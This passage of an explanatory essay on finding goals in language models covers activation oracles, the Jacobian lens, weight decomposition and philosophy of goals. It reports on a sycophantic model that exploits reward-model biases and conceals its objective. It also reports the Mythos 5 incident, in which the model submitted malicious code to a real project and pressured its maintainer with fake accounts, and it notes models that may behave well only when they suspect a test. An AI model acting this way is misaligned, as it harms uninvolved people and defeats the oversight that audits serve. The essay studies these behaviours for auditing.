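Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that each hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never been trained on activations from these models, but it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another test, they trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14 per cent of open-ended questions about the person, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered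 35 per cent. The facts were in the weights and not in the prompt, so some of them must have entered the activations when the model read the name.

Oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. It could then infer a likely motive from the conversation even if the model doesn't represent one. Asking an oracle about a hidden goal can also prompt it to mention one, whereas a natural language autoencoder receives no such hint. Oracles are still useful for checking a particular suspicion, and they were among the tools in AuditBench.

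### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses no second language model. For each layer, they compute

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Here h is an activation at that layer, and h_final is the activation after the last block, at the same position or a later one. The derivative shows how a small change in h would change h_final, and J is the average of this derivative over many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J, then applies the steps that normally turn a final activation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

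Averaging across many texts separates a concept from its use in a particular sentence. A representation of a spider might promote "eight" in a question about legs and "web" in one about silk. In the average, these effects should largely disappear, and the tendency to promote "spider" should remain.

The lens gives each token a direction at each layer. The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and has meaningful content only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers.

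The researchers tested whether the model uses this content in its reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the readout although it isn't in the prompt. When they swapped the activation's component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Such swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts.

They also represented the intermediate concepts without the lens, then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part produced the new answer 61 per cent of the time, even though that part typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the outside part produced it 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space content fixed. A method that favours high variance, such as a standard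 SAE, could therefore give little weight to the part this kind of reasoning depends on most.

### What the model does without them

Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Before the swap | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
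|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, when one sentence is in French | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout during all four tasks, but it affected only the first two. Some information appears in the readout only when a task calls for it. When the model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, though no numbers appear in the J-space. If the researchers ask how many characters a line has, numbers appear there, and changing them changes the answer.

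They compare the J-space to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. When they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. But when they did this over the widest range of layers, its accuracy fell to near zero on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step.

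The model did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, so Anthropic's summary of the study is too strong in describing the model as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". A model could likewise write down a consideration that it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

### Where a motive would fall

A goal that passes the test of recombination should depend on the J-space. If the sycophantic model learns of a new bias and works out how to exploit it in an unrelated answer, it has to use a concept flexibly, much as it does when it goes from "Spanish" to an author. A habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food comes up could work without the J-space. In the soup example, the general pathway would then depend on the J-space and the hardwired one would not, although this remains a prediction.

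Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the sycophantic model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and more often when the request invited a biased answer. Neither word appeared in a version of the model trained without the objective. But "Spanish" also appeared during tasks that didn't use it, so the readout doesn't show that "reward" and "bias" cause the biased answers. To test this, researchers could remove both words from the J-space and see whether the model still ends its poems with a verse about the poem.

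The comparison model also wasn't the informed model, and results for another model suggest that this matters. That model first learned about ways of cheating on coding tasks from synthetic documents, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. After the documents alone, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common in its J-space when it was about to answer ordinary coding requests. Reinforcement learning made them more common. An auditor who found these words therefore couldn't conclude that the model had already acquired the goal.

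A training experiment provides better evidence that J-space content can guide behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask about them, but did not train its behaviour during the task. They then tested it without interruptions on a task in which it had to report on work that contained a fabricated software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its J-space. Removing the directions for 176 related words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score.

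On a second test, which used instructions to deceive a user, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing related words raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement may depend on other J-space content or on changes that the lens doesn't detect. The words might also serve as reminders of a standard the model already had. If so, they would help the model act on a motive but wouldn't be the whole motive.

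A preference can also be present in the J-space and have no visible effect. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer involves the J-space. They also point out that the lens lists single tokens without showing how the tokens relate. "Reward" and "bias" could be part of a plan to exploit reward models or reflect the knowledge that reward models are biased. An auditor who found nothing suspicious in the J-space would have some evidence against deliberate scheming, but much less against a harmful habit.

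### Why a standing goal has to be in the weights

The informed and sycophantic models have the same architecture. If they receive exactly the same request for a soup recipe and one consistently gives "chocolate" a higher probability, the difference must come from their weights. The features and J-space words that distinguish the two models on this request also result from their different weights.

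The same reasoning applies between conversations, since no activations carry over. A list of the features active on one text can show the effects of a stored goal, but a goal that the text doesn't trigger may not affect the list.

This argument shows where the goal is stored, but it doesn't show that the goal occupies a separate part of the weights. Training might produce the goal through small changes to every weight matrix, and those changes would also affect the model's grammar and arithmetic.

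Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find separate parts in a model's weights, if they exist. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might involve neurons in several layers, but they expect it to correspond to a single direction in the space of all the model's weights. Removing that direction should not change the model's output when the fact isn't used. Similarly, a goal with its own part would affect the output on some texts but remain in the weights on all the others.

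### Splitting the weights into parts

The 2025 method splits a model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. The researchers trained the parts so that each input would need as few of them as possible and each part would be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and layers. They recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models but did not apply the method to a language model.

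Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend the approach to a small language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece detects one direction, v, in the matrix's input and writes another, u, to its output. The remainder, Δ, should be small and unnecessary. A separate network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number between g and 1, which leaves the essential pieces alone and weakens or removes others. The model's output should stay nearly the same. The full objective is

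L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

The first two terms measure how much the output changes when the unimportant pieces are weakened, either in the most damaging combination an optimiser can find or at random. The next two penalise using many pieces at once and using the same piece on many tokens. The last penalises a large remainder.

Searching for damaging combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises the score for admitting to an objective by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that removed all the apparently unimportant pieces together could discard them. Removing only the second raises the score by 2, so the stricter test counts both as important. A model trained to conceal something might contain a pair like this.

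The largest model that researchers have fully decomposed this way has 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 internal weight matrices into pieces, of which 9,972 are regularly used and about 205 matter at each token. Many pieces are easy to interpret, and pieces in attention layers often span several heads. The researchers edited one piece by hand and changed which emoticons the model predicts.

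The decomposition is far from complete. When the researchers kept only the pieces with some importance, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its training. The pieces labelled unimportant were not always safe to remove. A 20-step search for a damaging combination found one that changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search found one that changed it by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they expect much better results are possible.

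In larger models, researchers have decomposed individual matrices. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply a related method to one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They link each piece of the matrix to a feature of the activations and train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, without running the rest of the model. In a test on a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a language model was shown a set of examples for each piece and had to pick the one that didn't belong. It was right 62 per cent of the time with their pieces and 20 per cent of the time with pieces from the earlier method, which is the same as guessing.

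The new method drops the requirement that the model's output stay the same when unimportant pieces are removed in any combination, because that requirement had mixed or negative effects. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the worry that a transcoder can produce the right output through the wrong computation may apply here too.

Studying the weights still requires choosing the right texts, because both methods identify which pieces matter by running the model on a body of text. If a goal is never active on that text, the pieces that implement it look unimportant, and nothing in training pushes the method to separate them from the rest or from one another. The list of parts would then omit the goal, even though it is in the weights.

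An auditor with an earlier version of the model could narrow the search by decomposing only what fine-tuning changed, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest. For the sycophantic model, this would mean subtracting the informed model's weights from its own and decomposing the difference. The auditor would still have to run the model on requests that bring out the goal, since the difference would also contain everything else the second stage of training taught the model.

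## Goals as dispositions of the whole system

A decomposition could sort all of a model's weights into parts, none of which is a goal. The model might still have a goal because of how the parts work together.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example in *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), a critical review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could plan to chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early.

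Such a tendency could easily arise by accident. Suppose a program scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. After both sides have moved the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares from its starting position and 13 from h5. The program will be inclined to move the queen to h5, although nothing in its code singles out the queen. Deleting the count of reachable squares would change how the program uses all its pieces.

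### Goals as patterns of behaviour

Dennett calls the designer's way of talking the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), taking this stance means treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts what the system does, the system really has beliefs and desires, however it works inside. On this view, goals depend partly on interpretation, but whether the predictions come true is a fact about the system.

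Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) is more specific about the pattern. To believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to go to the fridge when you want a beer, to say yes if someone asks, to infer that you needn't go to the shop, and to feel surprised if it turns out to be empty. Nobody has to fit the whole profile. Someone who fits only part of it is an in-between case, and there may be no further fact about whether they believe there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel later extended this approach to other attitudes, including desires.

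We don't know whether language models feel anything, so the part of the profile about feelings may not apply to them, but the rest does. The idea of in-between cases also suits the sycophantic model, which exploits the held-out biases only some of the time. A dispositionalist can say that the model has the goal to some extent and describe the situations in which it shows, whereas someone who thinks a goal must be a definite internal item has to ask whether the model has that item.

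Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, brought this debate to language models in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith distinguishes the claim that networks represent many concepts as directions from the much stronger claim that everything a network does can be understood as computation on such features. Dennett's chess program shows how the stronger claim could fail, because a system can have a tendency that it doesn't explicitly represent. A complete and accurate list of a model's features might therefore leave out its goal.

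### Two objections

Fodor answered the chess example in *Psychosemantics* (1987) with the slogan "no intentional causation without explicit representation". On his view, a machine can follow a built-in rule without representing it explicitly, but it has to represent explicitly whatever its computations operate on. The chess program has to represent positions and possible moves because it compares them. It never has the thought about getting the queen out early, so that thought can't cause any of its moves.

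This is a principled way to divide the sycophantic model's behaviour. The hardwired pathway to chocolate would be like the chess program's habit with its queen. The rhymes after its poems would come closer to what Fodor calls a desire, since a representation of reward-model biases helps produce them.

Fodor also argued that thoughts must be built from reusable parts, because anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A goal that passes the test of recombination involves a similar ability. Dispositionalists can accept that some internal structure must explain this ability, but they disagree with Fodor about whether the goal is that structure or the ability itself. For an auditor, it matters more that flexible pursuit of a goal makes an internal representation of it likely, while a rigid tendency like the chess program's does not.

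Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that a system's behaviour determines what it thinks. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as an intelligent person, but it only looks up answers that other people worked out. If it gave a user helpful advice, it would be strange to say that it wanted to help.

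Nobody could build this machine, because with just 100 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, it would need 100²⁰ (10⁴⁰) stored conversations. But identical behaviour can also hide much less extreme differences, so auditors want to know why a model behaves as it does. A model that behaves well because its goal is honesty will pass the same tests as one that behaves well because it predicts that a grader will check.

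The dispositionalist has a good reply, which is that these two models would act differently if nobody were checking, so they have different dispositions and, on this view, different goals. Two models must share their goals only if they would act alike in every possible circumstance, and then any remaining difference between them wouldn't matter for safety. But auditors see only a small sample of circumstances, so they may still need to look inside the model.

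### Measuring a goal from choices alone

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns the intentional stance into a number. We propose a utility function, which assigns points to outcomes, and ask how well the pursuit of those points predicts what a system does. For a single choice among n actions, the formula is

MEG = max over m of E[log m(a) − log(1/n)]

Here a is the action the system takes, E is the average over its behaviour, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Each m is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. For each achievable average number of points, the candidates include the most random policy that gets that average. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. The score measures how much better the best-fitting candidate predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess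 would. When the system makes several choices, their terms are added together.

Suppose a model can either admit a mistake or hide it, and it admits 90 per cent of its mistakes. We propose that it values honesty and assign one point to every admission. The best-fitting candidate also admits 90 per cent of mistakes. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

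A model that chose at random would score 0, and one that always admitted its mistakes would score 1.

Suppose that a grader rewarded admissions in all these tests, and we propose instead that the model values the grader's approval. This utility function gives each action the same points as before, so the score is again 0.53. Repeating the same tests any number of times wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

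We can separate them by adding an equal number of tests in which the grader rewards hiding mistakes. If the model hides 90 per cent of its mistakes in these tests, the score for approval is still 0.53. The score for honesty falls to 0, because the model admits exactly half of its mistakes overall and a policy based on honesty can predict which half no better than chance. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3 followed the same logic, but changed what the model believed about the grader rather than the grader itself.

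Other goals would still fit the model's behaviour. The model might want approval for its own sake or as protection against being modified. We can infer a goal from behaviour only by assuming something about what the system believes, so the model might also value honesty but fail to recognise its mistakes when the grader rewards hiding them. The score doesn't even show whether the model seeks approval or avoids it. The candidates include policies that get very few points, so a model that reliably did what the grader disliked would get the same score for approval as one that reliably did what the grader liked. To tell them apart, we have to check how many points the best-fitting policy gets.

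For any consistent behaviour, we can invent a utility function that fits perfectly by giving a point for exactly what the system did in each situation. The measure is therefore informative only if we limit the utility functions we consider.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this measure on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. It also finds problems with looking for goals inside the model, because researchers must first decide which internal states would count as goals. This second problem is clearer with a definition from Baker and colleagues, who call information useful when it is relevant to the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls, for example, is useful to a rat looking for a place to climb out, but not to one looking for food. So we can't find a system's goals by first picking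 out its useful representations, because we would need to know the goals to pick them out.

The conclusion seems too strong when applied to comparing two explanations. Once someone has proposed honesty and approval as explanations and found a case where they predict different choices, the result is the same for any observer, though which explanations get proposed depends on the observer. In the original audit, for example, the team that could only chat with the sycophantic model measured its sycophancy but never found the explanation in terms of reward models.

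### Whose preferences does the sycophantic model follow?

If the Llama copy of the sycophantic model has the goal of pleasing reward models, telling it that reward models like something should influence it more than telling it that people like it. Two experiments have compared these effects.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated Marks and colleagues' test, in which a news article in the prompt attributes a new preference to reward models or to others. The Llama model followed the preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more often, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For the original Haiku model, the gap had widened by 11 percentage points over training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't give the number of samples for this test.

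An independent researcher described the other experiment in a 2026 forum post. The prompt stated one of five new preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The model then had to explain something like photosynthesis or how to make bread. It gave 50 answers for each combination of preference, evaluator and question, or 2,250 in total.

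| Who supposedly had the preference | Answers that fitted it |
|---|---|
| Reward models | 80.0% |
| Peer reviewers | 80.0% |
| General readers | 78.4% |

The same researcher had already looked for internal signs of concealment in the Llama model, using 3,573 pairs of replies in which one reply hid the objective and the other admitted to it. Of the sparse autoencoder's 65,536 features, 43 were reliably more active on the concealing replies. So the model seems to have an internal signature of hiding a goal, but shows no sign of the goal itself in its behaviour. A dispositionalist would give more weight to the behaviour and conclude that the model has no general goal of pleasing reward models.

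Neither half of this result is well established. The model was reading existing replies, and replies that conceal an objective naturally use different words from confessions. One of the features is most active on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and some also distinguish the two kinds of reply in ordinary Llama. The features may be detecting evasive wording rather than anything about the model's own objective.

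The test of preferences has bigger problems. It counts an answer as following the preference for bullet points if it has more than three line breaks, and as mentioning a historical figure if it contains the digits "18". Ordinary answers would often pass, and the test has no baseline of answers to prompts that stated no preference. The 80 per cent could therefore mostly reflect how the model normally writes. The 2,250 answers also cover only 15 combinations of preference and question, so they are less informative than a sample of that size would usually be.

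The published code also gives the model plain text without conversation formatting. In the original Haiku model, the main feature for reward-model biases was almost never active without that formatting. If the Llama model is similar, the experiment may have left out the condition that activates the goal.

Even with better measurements, a helpful assistant might follow any preference stated in a prompt, no matter whose it is. A stronger test would state conflicting preferences, for example that reward models like bullet points and readers dislike them.

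Still, the results of the two experiments are consistent. The Llama model exploits held-out biases that it learned about during training, but seems to make little special use of reward-model preferences that it reads about in a prompt. Its disposition is probably narrower than "do whatever reward models like", and narrower than the Haiku model's. Finding the same feature active across several biases would not have revealed this difference.

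### Replaying an attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise that involved breaking into a simulated network to retrieve hidden data called the flag. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

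During the exercise, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters invented for the test. It may have attacked only because it believed they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing what the model knew.

On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code was submitted and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including some indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and one indicating that the attack would not lead to the flag. Starting from each version of the summary, they either let the model continue its task, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it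 directly about the maintainer. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

Adding clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack without stopping it. With about four clarifications, the model said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run, counting preparation for a further attack as continuing. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

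Järviniemi and colleagues stress that even this instruction sometimes failed. But facts about who would be harmed had no visible effect on whether the model continued, while a direct prohibition had a large one, a drop from 25 runs to 3. The model therefore looks more like one that pursues its task by any route that nobody has explicitly forbidden than one set on attacking the maintainer at any cost.

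A false belief can't fully explain the attack either, at least if the model's answers show what it believes. However, when the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, with all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 became more likely during the attack to say that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. In 18 of 25 runs, another model judged that the results Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime counted against a connection to the exercise, and in only 1 run did it judge that they counted in favour of one.

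Mythos 5's justifications were often poor. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

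The clarification about the flag makes that motive less certain. Like removing the locked door in the grid experiment, it takes away the reason for a step that used to serve the goal. A model whose only goal was the flag, and which accepted the clarification, should have tried another route. Mythos 5 may not have accepted it. It may also have been following an existing plan, since the edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps with the attack at the top. Järviniemi and colleagues didn't test a summary without the list, so the experiment can't distinguish a strong drive to finish the task from a tendency to follow any plan the model has already written down.

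Schwitzgebel's account fits the mismatch between answers and actions quite well. When asked, Mythos 5 has the dispositions of a system that believes the maintainer is real, but it lacks them while it is working. A dispositionalist can call this an in-between case without deciding which belief is the model's true one. But an engineer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether the model represents the maintainer as real during the attack and doesn't use that representation, or whether the representation is absent until someone asks. The model's actions, answers and written reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues relied on, can't show which is true, but examining its activations during the attack might.

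### Models that refrain for different reasons

The researchers also tested whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. They placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises, each with a clearly defined target, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. They also looked at the written reasoning of models that stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
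|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows are a realistic version of Block's problem. Neither model ever tried to deliver the code, but GPT-5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mostly that it expected the attack to be difficult. If these are accurate, it might attack when the obstacles are smaller, while Opus 5.5 might not. The models would then have different dispositions despite having the same scores, which could be tested by making the attack easier.

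The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is harder to interpret. In only 2 per cent of runs did Mythos 5 consider in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer models suspected this much more often. They may have better motives, or they may behave well when they suspect a test. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, since it stated in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. In both cases, the models' beliefs about the test make it hard to infer their goals, and more simulated tests of the same kind won't help.

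### What the view predicts

If a goal need not be an internal part, researchers shouldn't expect the graphs of different answers to share a feature just because the answers serve the same goal. Suppressing any small group of features should weaken some of the behaviour and leave the rest. Two models with the same training but different random starting points might pursue the same goal through quite different circuits. A detector built for one could then fail on the other, though behavioural tests should transfer better.

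The soup answer fits this view because the model had two separate routes to chocolate. The poem and the list of law schools fit it less well because the same bias features contributed to both, although the interventions were too strong to show how much.

A cleaner experiment could count strongly against the dispositional view as a guide for auditors. Researchers would identify a few features from a handful of biased answers, then set those features in the sycophantic model to the values they have in the informed model on the same requests. Suppose this stopped the sycophantic model from exploiting nearly all 52 biases, including ones nobody had traced, and left its other abilities intact. If giving the informed model the sycophantic model's feature values also made it exploit the biases, the goal would have a location in any sense an auditor cares about.

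A philosopher could still say that the features are only the basis of the goal, just as the arrangement of molecules in glass is the basis of its fragility. That would preserve the definition of a goal as a disposition of the whole system, but not the expectation that a search for an internal part is likely to fail.

Researchers could also test the practical question directly by giving one group of auditors a large record of a model's behaviour and another group the same record along with the model's features and circuits. Both groups would predict what the model does in circumstances unlike any in the record. If goals are best understood as patterns in behaviour, the second group should have little advantage. If the second group consistently predicted changes in behaviour that the first group missed, the features and circuits would help explain behaviour in a way that the pattern alone can't.
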